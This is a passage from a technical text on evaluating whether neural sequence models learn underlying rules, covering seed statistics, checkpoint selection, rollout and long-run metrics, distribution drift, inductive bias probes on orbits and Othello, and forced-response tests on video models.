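The model receives five numbers, such as 50, 49, 41, 43 and 4. The first four satisfy (50 ? 49) ? 41 = 43, and the model has to identify the missing operators. Here they are XOR and OR, because 50 XOR 49 = 3 and 3 OR 41 = 43. The model then applies the second operator to the intermediate result and the fifth number, which gives 3 OR 4 = 7. There are 49 ordered pairs of operators, and for each test the model trains on 48 of them and is tested on the one left out.

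The table shows the results for the four pairs that Gray analysed in detail. The transformer's scores are averages over three runs.

| Withheld pair | Transformer, writing out the steps | Transformer, naming operators only | Kernel baseline | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% | 13.8% | 100% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
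| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 99.8% |

The solver first works out each operator's table from the training examples and then tries every pair. Its scores show that the training data contain almost all the information needed, so the transformer's errors come from the model rather than the data. Across all 49 pairs, the transformer averaged 41.8 per cent and the kernel baseline 4.3 per cent.

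A nearest-neighbour baseline scored 0 per cent on every pair, but this is weaker evidence against a shortcut than the 0 per cent for parity. If the baseline copies a complete answer from training, it can never name the withheld pair, because no training answer contains it. A baseline that chose each operator separately would be a fairer test.

The transformer seems to identify the two operators separately. When Gray replaced the third and fourth numbers with values that fitted a different second operator, the model identified the new operator 77 to 100 per cent of the time. When Gray changed the first two numbers instead, it still identified the original second operator at least 94 per cent of the time.

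However, Gray's method for choosing which version of each model to test needs checking. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and Gray picked the one that scored highest on an evaluation set. The final scores come from a separate set of 500 examples per pair, so no checkpoint was chosen for lucky results on those examples. But Gray doesn't specify whether the evaluation set included the withheld pair. If it did, the selection favoured checkpoints that happened to do well on that pair, and it used answers that the split was meant to withhold.

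Checkpoint selection alone is unlikely to explain a score of 73 per cent. It could matter more for NAND followed by OR, where the three runs scored 37.0, 47.6 and 78.6 per cent. Choosing each checkpoint by its accuracy on the 48 training pairs and testing again would remove the doubt.

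## Scoring runs, rollouts and whole distributions

Training runs with different seeds usually end with similar scores on familiar cases but often differ on held-out ones, because the training data may allow several solutions and the seed can determine which one the network reaches. A result therefore depends on how many runs the experimenters trained, when they stopped each one and what they measured.

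### Successes and failures across seeds

In the 2018 experiments, the tree network that had to learn its word assignment had an average error of 2.82 per cent at *k* = 2, with a standard deviation of 8.18. None of its ten runs had an error close to that average. One run got 26 per cent of the questions wrong, so the other nine must have averaged about 0.2 per cent. MAC's average error was 9.21 per cent, and only one of its ten runs succeeded.

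A standard t-test on these two averages gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is weak evidence of a difference. Bahdanau and colleagues instead counted a run as a success if its error was below 1 per cent, and used Fisher's exact test to compare 9 successes in 10 runs with 1 in 10. If the choice of network made no difference, the ten successes would fall at random among the twenty runs, which can happen in 184,756 equally likely ways. A split of 9 to 1 accounts for 10 × 10 = 100 of these and a split of 10 to 0 for one more. Including the same splits in MAC's favour doubles the total:

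p = 2 × (100 + 1) / 184,756 ≈ 0.001

The p-value was the same for any threshold between 1 and 5 per cent, so the result does not depend on a convenient choice of threshold. It is still best to fix the threshold before looking at the results.

The test's sample size is the number of runs, not the number of questions. A million test questions would measure each run's error very precisely but wouldn't show how a run with another seed would perform. With three runs per network, the p-value is 0.1 even if one network succeeds in all three runs and the other in none.

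Failures need the same care. If a network succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For five runs, that chance stays above 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 45 per cent:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

A network that fails in five runs out of five might still succeed with nearly half of all seeds. Ten consecutive failures lower this upper bound to 26 per cent, and 59 lower it to 5 per cent. MAC succeeded in 3 of 15 runs at *k* = 1. If its true success rate was 20 per cent, there was a one-in-three chance that a set of only five runs would all fail.

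In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was addition, with lengths of up to 35 in training and 40 in the test. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. On a counting task, the average across all runs fell over some range of sizes while the average of the successful runs kept rising. The success rate and the average score of the successful runs are therefore worth reporting separately.

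All-or-nothing scoring can create two clusters artificially, but the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also found that single-layer networks never handled the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy on familiar lengths. After hundreds of failures, rather than just five, it is reasonable to conclude that the network can't learn the task in that form.

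### Agreement between runs

When several runs fail, it helps to know whether they fail in the same way. Fleiss's κ measures how often runs agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and *E* is the share expected by chance. Five of the 2018 chain networks had a κ of 0.05. If they answered "yes" half the time, *E* is 0.5 and pairs of them agreed on average on about 52.5 per cent of the questions.

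Accurate runs often agree because they are both right. Two runs that each answer 80 per cent of yes-no questions correctly, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of them, which gives a κ of 0.36. Only agreement well above that level suggests the runs share a wrong rule.

Numerical predictions are more informative than yes-no answers because they can be wrong in many ways. In the grid of decay rates and frequencies, for example, a network that relies only on the decay rate predicts different wrong values from one that relies only on the frequency. If every run makes the same one of these errors, the network is consistently biased towards that shortcut, and training more seeds is unlikely to help. If the predictions are scattered, the training data evidently did not determine the answer for this kind of network, and training with another seed might produce the right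 solution.

### Stopping too early

Many experimenters stop training when the score on familiar cases stops improving, so they can miss generalisation that comes later. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on language tasks such as turning statements into questions, where two rules fit the training data but only one works on the test sentences. Earlier studies had reported less than 20 per cent accuracy on these tests. With much longer training, average accuracy over ten seeds reached 80 per cent, long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off.

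Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found the same problem in a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas. In the original experiment, training stopped early and accuracy on the systematic test was 35 per cent. Turning off early stopping in the original code raised this to 65 per cent, and other changes to the network and its training raised it to 81 per cent. All the versions they compared scored about 100 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence, so that score could not show which one generalised best.

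### Two clocks

Training for too long carries the opposite risk, because a model may start to reproduce its training data. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured when each of these things happens. Their models generated grids of 36 black or white cells, which the researchers had divided into groups of equal size. Every group in the training images contained an even number of black cells. During training, they repeatedly generated new images and recorded two times:

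- The rule time is the first training step at which more than 90 per cent of the generated images reliably obey the rule in every group.
- The memorisation time is the first step at which more than 10 per cent are reliably exact copies of training images.

Between these two times, the model mostly generates images that are both correct and new. The researchers call this interval the innovation window. The table shows the rule time for diffusion models trained on 4,096 images.

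| Cells per group | Rule time in training steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | About 100,000 |
| 6 | Varies between runs |
| 9 or more | Not reached in 1 million |

The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule but grew with the number of training images, *N*:

diffusion model: 35 × *N*^1.14 steps

GPT-style transformer: 2.1 × *N*^0.97 steps

For 4,096 images, these formulas give about 460,000 steps for the diffusion model and 6,700 for the transformer, which generates the cells one at a time. A training length that suits one model may be far too long for another. More data can also make a harder rule learnable by delaying memorisation. With six cells per group, the diffusion model memorised sets of 1,024 or 2,048 images before it could learn the rule, but it learned the rule from larger sets.

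Rule accuracy alone would not distinguish the two outcomes, because a copy of a training image also obeys the rule. The designer should likewise report how many generated sequences are both correct and absent from the training data.

Even a new and correct image is fairly weak evidence that a model has learned parity. There are only 32 valid groups of six cells, and 4,096 images contain 24,576 groups, so every valid group almost certainly occurs many times in training. A model could produce such an image by memorising the 32 groups and recombining them. Wang and colleagues found that most of the valid groups their models generated, for sizes up to 12, occurred in training. To test for the parity rule itself, a designer would have to withhold some valid groups from training, much as Gray withheld one pattern of an automaton.

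The seed mattered most near the limit of what the models could learn. With six cells per group and 4,096 images, two of three diffusion runs learned the rule after about 100,000 steps, while the third began to memorise. With 65,536 images, only one of three succeeded. With four cells per group and these larger training sets, the runs behaved almost identically. If only a few extra runs are possible, they are most useful in the hardest settings.

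### Choosing a checkpoint

Keeping the checkpoint with the best score on the held-out cases spoils the test, even when both early and late checkpoints can be poor. Suppose a model's answer for a hidden entry in a binary rule table switches at random from one checkpoint to the next. The chance that at least one of ten checkpoints has the right answer is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new sequences won't reveal the problem, because that checkpoint does contain the right entry, even though the information came from the experimenter's choice rather than the training data.

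Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate validation set of cases that also require generalisation, possibly easier ones than those in the final test. In the six-by-six grid of decay rates and frequencies, the designer could use six withheld systems to choose the checkpoint and another six for the final score. If each set includes every rate and every frequency once, at most four systems per rate and per frequency remain for training (*k* = 4). Choosing the checkpoint this way still uses information about systems outside the training set, so the designer should report this with the results.

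A stricter approach is to fix the number of training steps in advance, report the last checkpoint's score and plot the held-out score throughout training. The plot shows readers whether the model was still improving or had passed its best, but doesn't affect the main result.

### One step, many steps and conserved quantities

One-step error, measured when the model receives the true earlier values, can rank models differently from rollout error. A model with lower error on either measure has not necessarily learned the dynamics better.

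Suppose the true system is an oscillator that turns 45° per step and never decays. Model A also turns 45° per step but loses 0.1 per cent of its amplitude each time. Model B keeps its amplitude but turns 45.1° per step.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error, as a share of amplitude | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Amplitude left after 1,800 steps | 17% | 100% |
| Rollout error at step 1,800, as a share of the original amplitude | 83% | 200% |

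Model A has the lower error on both measures, although its oscillation is dying out. Model B still oscillates steadily, but it is half a cycle ahead of the true system and so at the opposite end of its swing.

Checking a conserved quantity such as energy makes model A's fault obvious. An oscillator's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so model A has lost 97 per cent of its energy by step 1,800, while model B has lost none. But an energy check can't detect that model B runs slightly too fast, and a model that froze a pendulum at the top of its swing would also pass. The check is therefore useful alongside prediction error but can't replace it.

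### Long-run statistics for chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, even a perfect copy of the rule will have a large rollout error unless it starts from exactly the right state. In the Lorenz system, small errors grow roughly as e^(0.9*t*), where *t* is time. An error of one part in a million becomes as large as the motion itself after about 15 time units. Making the starting state a thousand times more accurate delays this by less than 8 units.

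After that, squared error can favour the wrong model. If a quantity has variance *σ*², the squared difference between two unrelated paths of the same system averages 2*σ*², whereas a model that always predicts the mean has an average error of only *σ*². A constant forecast therefore scores better than a perfect simulation started from a slightly wrong state.

Some forecasting models do end up motionless. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* reports that they often settle at a fixed point or in a simple cycle when the true system is chaotic. The paper uses the prediction error only for the first ten steps, and scores 10,000-step runs with two other measures. One compares how much time the model and the true system spend in each region of the state space. The other compares their power spectra, which show how strongly each frequency contributes to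 the motion, using the Hellinger distance:

*H* = √(1 − Σ √(*p*·*q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of total power at a given frequency in the true system and in the model. If the true system spreads its power evenly over four frequencies and the model puts all of it in one of them, *H* is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. On 54 unseen systems, the paper's own model, DynaMix, did better on both long-run measures than every forecasting model it was compared with. Ten steps ahead, it only matched the strongest of them, so a short test would not have shown the difference.

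A small one-step error does not guarantee good long-run behaviour, either. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a network on the Lorenz system until its average relative error on test points was below 5 per cent. Its long runs still followed paths unlike those of the true system. They then trained networks to match the true derivatives as well, which measure how a small change in the current state alters the next one. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the states that the true and learned systems visit, which is the average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

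| Type of network | Trained on states only | Trained on states and derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy for the equations of motion themselves. The derivatives matter because they determine whether a small error grows or shrinks. A generator can supply them easily, but a model trained on them gets more information about the rule than the sequences alone contain.

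*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) tested models on 135 chaotic systems and found that those whose forecasts stayed accurate for longer generally also reproduced the shape of the system's long-run motion better. But a small transformer with fairly weak forecasts captured that shape as well as large pretrained models did.

A model can match a system's long-run statistics without having learned the right rule. In Zhang and Gilpin's later experiments, copying from the context matched those statistics better than six forecasting models did. A recording of the system played backwards would get perfect scores on both of the measures used for DynaMix, because it visits the same states and has the same power spectrum, but its one-step predictions would be wrong. A test on a chaotic system therefore needs to measure short-run error as well as long-run statistics. Running the generator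 twice from different starting states and comparing the two runs shows the long-run score to expect from a perfect model.

### Plausible paths with the wrong distribution

A model can also generate paths that each look reasonable but occur in the wrong proportions. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, call this physical misgeneralisation. In one example, a model was trained on paths through a maze whose lengths were spread evenly over a fixed range. The paths it generated also led through the maze, but they tended to be longer.

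To measure the effect, they choose a quantity *r*, such as length or energy, and a distribution *π*(*r*) that the training paths should follow. The model sees only the paths, never *r*. They then estimate *r* for each generated path and compare the resulting distribution, *π*ₘ(*r*), with the intended one:

drift = ½ ∫ |*π*ₘ(*r*) − *π*(*r*)| d*r*

The drift is the share of paths whose value of *r* would have to change to restore the intended distribution. If four equal ranges should each contain 25 per cent of the paths but contain 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent, the drift is 0.1.

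Three of their tasks use simple sequences of 64 steps. One is a sine wave with a period *r* between 32 and 128 steps. Another is the logistic map, with its growth parameter between 0 and 4. The third is the tent map, with *r* between 0 and 2:

*x*(*t*+1) = *r* × min(*x*(*t*), 1 − *x*(*t*))

For these three, they trained diffusion models on 200,000 sequences and generated 10,000 from each. They also tested the maze and a simulated double pendulum with energies spread evenly from 5 to 40.

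| Task | Quantity | Drift of true paths | Drift of generated paths, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Period | 0.003–0.004 | 0.026, 0.041, 0.044 |
| Tent map | *r* | 0.003–0.004 | 0.186, 0.193, 0.204 |
| Logistic map | Growth parameter | 0.003–0.004 | 0.097, 0.155, 0.133 |
| Double pendulum | Energy | 0.040 | 0.164, 0.153, 0.136 |
| Maze | Path length | 0.039–0.041 | 0.361, 0.431, 0.392 |

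On the tent map, the diffusion models generated too many sequences with *r* between about 1.1 and 1.4 and too few above 1.5. Tripling the training time reduced the drift only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.178. A transformer that generated the tent map one step at a time had the same problem, with a drift of 0.368.

Nishi and colleagues explain the drift by small errors that push the measured quantity more often in one direction than the other. Suppose *r* has two values, each intended for half of the paths. If errors make a share *K*₁₂ of the first group look like the second, and a share *K*₂₁ of the second look like the first, the measured share of the second value is

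½ + ½(*K*₁₂ − *K*₂₁)

With *K*₁₂ = 0.20 and *K*₂₁ = 0.05, it is 57.5 per cent instead of 50. In the maze, slight detours make a path longer. For the pendulum, the researchers estimate speed from differences between successive positions, so jitter looks like extra energy.

Attempts to correct the drift had mixed results. Showing the model more sequences with under-represented values didn't help on the tent map and raised the pendulum's drift to between 0.42 and 0.67. Telling the model which value to produce cut the tent map's drift to below 0.03 but left the pendulum's at 0.17 to 0.20. The most reliable method was to re-encode the paths so that small errors in the code no longer favoured particular values, which brought the drift below 0.05 on every task. This method requires knowing the quantity in advance, so it can correct a chosen distribution, but its success doesn't show that the model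 has learned the underlying rule.

None of these experiments held out any values of *r*, so drift can occur without any gap in the training data. A designer who wants to test distributions on held-out systems should first measure the drift on familiar ones. The measured drift also depends on the number of generated paths. If the designer sorts 100 paths into 20 equal ranges, even a perfect model will show a drift of about 0.17 by chance, as much as the pendulum model's. With 10,000 paths, it falls to about 0.02.

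Another useful test is to add random noise to the true paths, scaled to the model's typical error, and measure the drift. When Nishi and colleagues did this for the tent map, the resulting distribution was 0.046 away from the model's, while the model's was 0.186 away from the intended one. A more detailed imitation of the model's errors, which swaps in similar fragments from other sequences, reduced the distance from the model's distribution to 0.020. Random errors of that size are therefore enough to produce most of the drift on the tent map, even in a model that has learned the right rule.

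## Testing for the rule beyond prediction accuracy

A model can predict unseen systems very accurately without using the law that governs them. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applies to falling objects and tides. For one planet orbiting one star, both approaches give the same positions, so a score based on predicted positions cannot show which one a model has learned.

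In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems of one to ten planets. The model received the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On held-out systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the true positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had always repeated the previous position. The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

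### The inductive bias probe

Their method relies on the fact that a learner's assumptions affect how it generalises from a few examples. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics describes an orbit by the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies, and expects any new physical quantity to depend on these. The inductive bias probe checks whether a pretrained model generalises in the same way:

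1. Choose the state that the model ought to track.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples, each based on a different random function.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their answers for pairs of inputs.

The probe doesn't mark any single answer as right or wrong, because many functions of the state could fit the 100 examples. It checks whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike. When the number of states is finite and every output is 0 or 1, it gives two scores:

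respecting states = how often a copy gives the same answer for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing states = 1 − how often a copy gives the same answer for two inputs in different states

For example, suppose an object starts at position 1 in a row, and each input is a series of moves. Four copies, each fine-tuned on different random labels for the positions, give these answers:

| Moves | Final position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
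|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay, right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows agree for three of the four copies, so the score for respecting states is 0.75. Comparing each of those rows with the third gives five agreements out of eight, so the score for distinguishing states is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Copies that tracked the position perfectly would score 1 on the first measure and about 0.5 on the second, since random labels give two positions the same value half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always outputs 1 would respect states perfectly but fail to distinguish them, so both scores are needed.

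The state of a solar system varies continuously, so the planet test compared distances between answers. The reference was an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. Copies of the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Missing information could explain part of this failure, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and so is hard to infer from the positions. A second version of the experiment avoided this problem by using pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths around their common centre reveal both masses. It also tested each copy on trajectories for which the copy had already been given two outputs, but the results were still poor.

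### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested a quantity that any physicist would calculate from the state. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *G*·*m*₁·*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 others. To describe its predictions, they ran symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of values, on five random samples of 1,000 predictions.

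| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. More likely, its predictions followed no short formula, so each search found a different poor fit.

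The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law from an oracle's predictions in all five samples. The oracle was a nearest-neighbour method that predicted each force from the two training cases whose true states were most similar to the new one. Earlier tests used this kind of predictor as the opposite of a rule, but here it succeeded because it measured similarity in the right variables. The force test therefore shows whether a model holds the state in a form it can easily reuse, which is not quite the same as whether it follows Newton's law.

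### Positions in a row and Othello boards

The probe gave similar results for two systems with a finite number of states. One was a row of two to five positions, like the example above. The other was the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces and the model is given only the list of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move.

Every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello and 100 per cent of the time in the row. The score in the row is weak evidence that a network tracks the position, because "stay" is legal everywhere and a model that always predicted it would also score 100 per cent. On the probe with five positions, the LSTM did best, with 0.78 for respecting states and 0.92 for distinguishing them, and the transformer did worst, with 0.48 and 0.68.

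In randomly chosen Othello games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A model that only compared which moves had occurred would therefore seem to know the board. To guard against this shortcut, the researchers used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders.

The table compares networks pretrained on Othello with untrained ones that started from random weights. The last column gives their accuracy on a separate task, predicting whether black or white has more pieces.

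| Network | Respecting states, untrained → pretrained | Distinguishing states, untrained → pretrained | Accuracy on the new task, untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

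Pretraining did not raise either of the transformer's probe scores, but it raised accuracy on the new task by 20 points. That task depends only on the board, so the transformer must have learned something useful about boards that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on three such tasks, though the correlation between probe score and accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.96.

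The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples per dataset, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, the first score fell to 0.58 and the second rose to 0.85. Anyone who uses the probe should report the scores at several dataset sizes.

Its most useful result may be that the networks evidently tended to group together states that led to the same next prediction, instead of tracking the full state. Many different Othello boards allow exactly the same next moves. The pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and every network showed the same pattern in both systems. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves.

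### Continuous coordinates and short contexts

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on planetary orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each of the 7,000 values of a coordinate had its own embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Neighbouring values start with embeddings no more alike than those of distant values, so the network has to learn from the data which values are close together.

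Liu and colleagues checked how well the model's embeddings preserved position by using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers with the weights fitted to reproduce some quantity. On the embeddings of the published model, the best probe for each coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces, without an accurate map of positions. But the model's excellent predictions suggest that it did preserve fine differences in position, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

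They measured the effect of the encoding on simple sine waves. With *V* possible values and *D* training points, the share of variation that the probe missed was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of values requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Reducing the number of values from 7,000 to 128 helped far more than enlarging the embeddings.

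Continuous coordinates remove the need to learn a map, but small errors then build up quickly in a rollout and can send the planet into the sun. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than rounded ones. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the positions in the context during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave lower rollout errors than rounded ones for every amount of training data.

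These changes produced accurate forecasts but not Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten the context. With a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's law gives the next position from the latest two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δ*t*² × acceleration

One study trained transformers with different context lengths and looked in their activations for quantities describing the force on a planet and quantities describing its elliptical orbit, including the ellipse's length, width and orientation. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes.

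| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a transformer with a short context learns Newton's approach and one with a long context learns Kepler's, with a gradual transition in between. The long context also gave more accurate forecasts, so anyone choosing between these models by prediction error would have picked the Keplerian one, which fits ellipses.

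The force result could arise even if the network never calculated the force as a separate step. If the network holds the two known positions and its own prediction in linear form, a linear probe can find the force by adding and subtracting them. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 might have known positions (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0) and a predicted position of (0.980, 0.199), with a time step of 0.2. Rearranging the formula gives a horizontal acceleration of (0.980 − 2 × 1 + 0.980) / 0.2², or about −1, which is correct.

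The short context also works only because the task is simpler. Every star in Liu and colleagues' simulations has the same mass, and every sequence has the same time step. If the star's mass varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not determine the third, and a model would need at least three to work out how strongly the star pulls.

### The transformer or the encoding?

All of Liu and colleagues' networks were transformers, so the original failure can't be a fixed limit of that design. The encoding doesn't fully explain it either, because networks with better coordinates and a long context learned ellipses rather than the law. Restricting the context to two positions also builds in part of the answer, that the law depends only on position and velocity. As with the tree networks in SQOOP, people chose a structure that suits the rule.

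Liu and colleagues looked for representations of forces inside the networks, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. A network might pass the first test and fail the second.

A later experiment by Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, is closer to the original because it kept the 7,000 values and the long context, though it changed other parts of the training. The model that predicted forces best was trained to predict each planet's movement relative to its star. An extra training objective made its internal representation of a planet change predictably as the planet moved. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The average cosine was 0.337 for the plain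 model and 0.544 for the best one.

So a fine-grained encoding does not rule out better force predictions, although 0.544 is still far from 1 and comes from a single pretraining run. Again, the model that predicted forces best did not give the most accurate forecasts on ordinary orbits. Its average squared error was 0.140, compared with 0.063 for the best forecaster.

### Whether fine-tuning damages the evidence

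In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to fine-tuning because it changes a network's weights and may therefore erase the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared a linear probe on the frozen network with full fine-tuning. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar parameters, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates had a correlation of 0.45, so the network had put the information into a more accessible form.

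They also found a likely cause. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning data had the same mass, although the masses in pretraining varied widely. During fine-tuning, the network's internal signals for speed and distance weakened, while its signal for mass remained.

This comparison doesn't isolate the damage done by fine-tuning, because the frozen probe apparently learned from examples with varied masses. Examples of forces around only one kind of star can't show how force changes with the star's mass. Training the probe on the same narrow data as the fine-tuned model would show how much of the gap is due to the data. This objection doesn't apply to the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model behind them on 9,000 systems with varied masses.

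The frozen probe did not recover Newton's law cleanly either, as symbolic regression on its output gave a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. A linear probe on an untrained network of the same size would have been a stricter control than one on the raw coordinates, because even random layers can make a nonlinear quantity easier to read.

Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. Internò and colleagues tested models that predicted the next state poorly on simulations of exploding stars. A probe on the frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut this error to 18 per cent because the network learned the new task directly. Designers who use fine-tuning should therefore compare the pretrained network with an untrained one, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello.

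### Forced-response tests

Another approach checks the network's output, rather than its internals, for specific consequences of the law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* does this for six pretrained video models. The researchers used 5,206 simulated 12-second videos to adapt each model to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. Each model receives the ceiling's movement and has to generate the lamp's movement, which engineers call its forced response.

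The researchers tested three consequences of the law, each requiring a more complete version of it:

- Resonance: the lamp swings most when the ceiling moves at the lamp's natural frequency.
- The arc: a rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it rises at both ends of its swing.
- Softening: large swings take slightly longer than small ones.

For a swing that reaches an angle of *θ* radians, the period is approximately

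*T* = *T*₀ × (1 + *θ*²/16)

where *T*₀ is the period of a very small swing. Between 10° and 60°, the period grows by about 7 per cent. The simplest approximation to a pendulum has the same period at every angle, so a model that had learned only that would show no growth.

Softening accounts for only 0.74 per cent of the squared movement in the training videos, so leaving it out would barely change an ordinary error score. To measure softening directly, the researchers released the lamp at different angles under a still ceiling and divided the growth in the model's period by the true growth. A model whose period grew by 5 per cent when the true figure was 7.1 would score 0.7. All six models reproduced the resonance. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five also reproduced the arc and the softening, with median softening scores from 0.60 to 1.32. To pass, a model only had to be closer to the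 true law than to the simpler approximation, so some passes were quite inaccurate.

A model could have passed by copying the period from those two seconds, so the researchers replaced them with a swing that ended in the same frame but followed the simpler approximation. A model that copied this swing's period would have shown no softening, but the scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.20. In another test, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. The best model, Wan, responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

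The experiments also separate failure to learn a law from missing information about the state. The model Hunyuan had the second-lowest error on ordinary videos, but when given a single frame of a lamp released at 60°, it generated a lamp that stayed frozen in the air. When given two seconds of motion ending in the same position, it generated a swinging lamp whose period showed the softening. A single frame gives the lamp's position but not its velocity, and in the training videos the lamp always started at rest. A test with only the single frame would have suggested that Hunyuan had not learned how pendulums move.

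Overall error can be a misleading measure of whether a model has learned the rule. In videos of a rocking block, supplying the true earlier frames reduced the error by about a fifth, but the block still lost less than half the speed it should have at each impact. Removing a small component from one model raised its error 4.5-fold, mostly because the lamp swung as if its rod were too short, but all three effects remained intact.

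Two models with no earlier training on video had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, and both reproduced the softening when given earlier motion. But they failed on unfamiliar poses and on scenes with several lamps, which suggests that Wan's wider training helped it apply the law in new settings.

Designers can build similar tests for sequences of numbers. Suppose the generator adds an external push *u*(*t*) to the linear recurrence:

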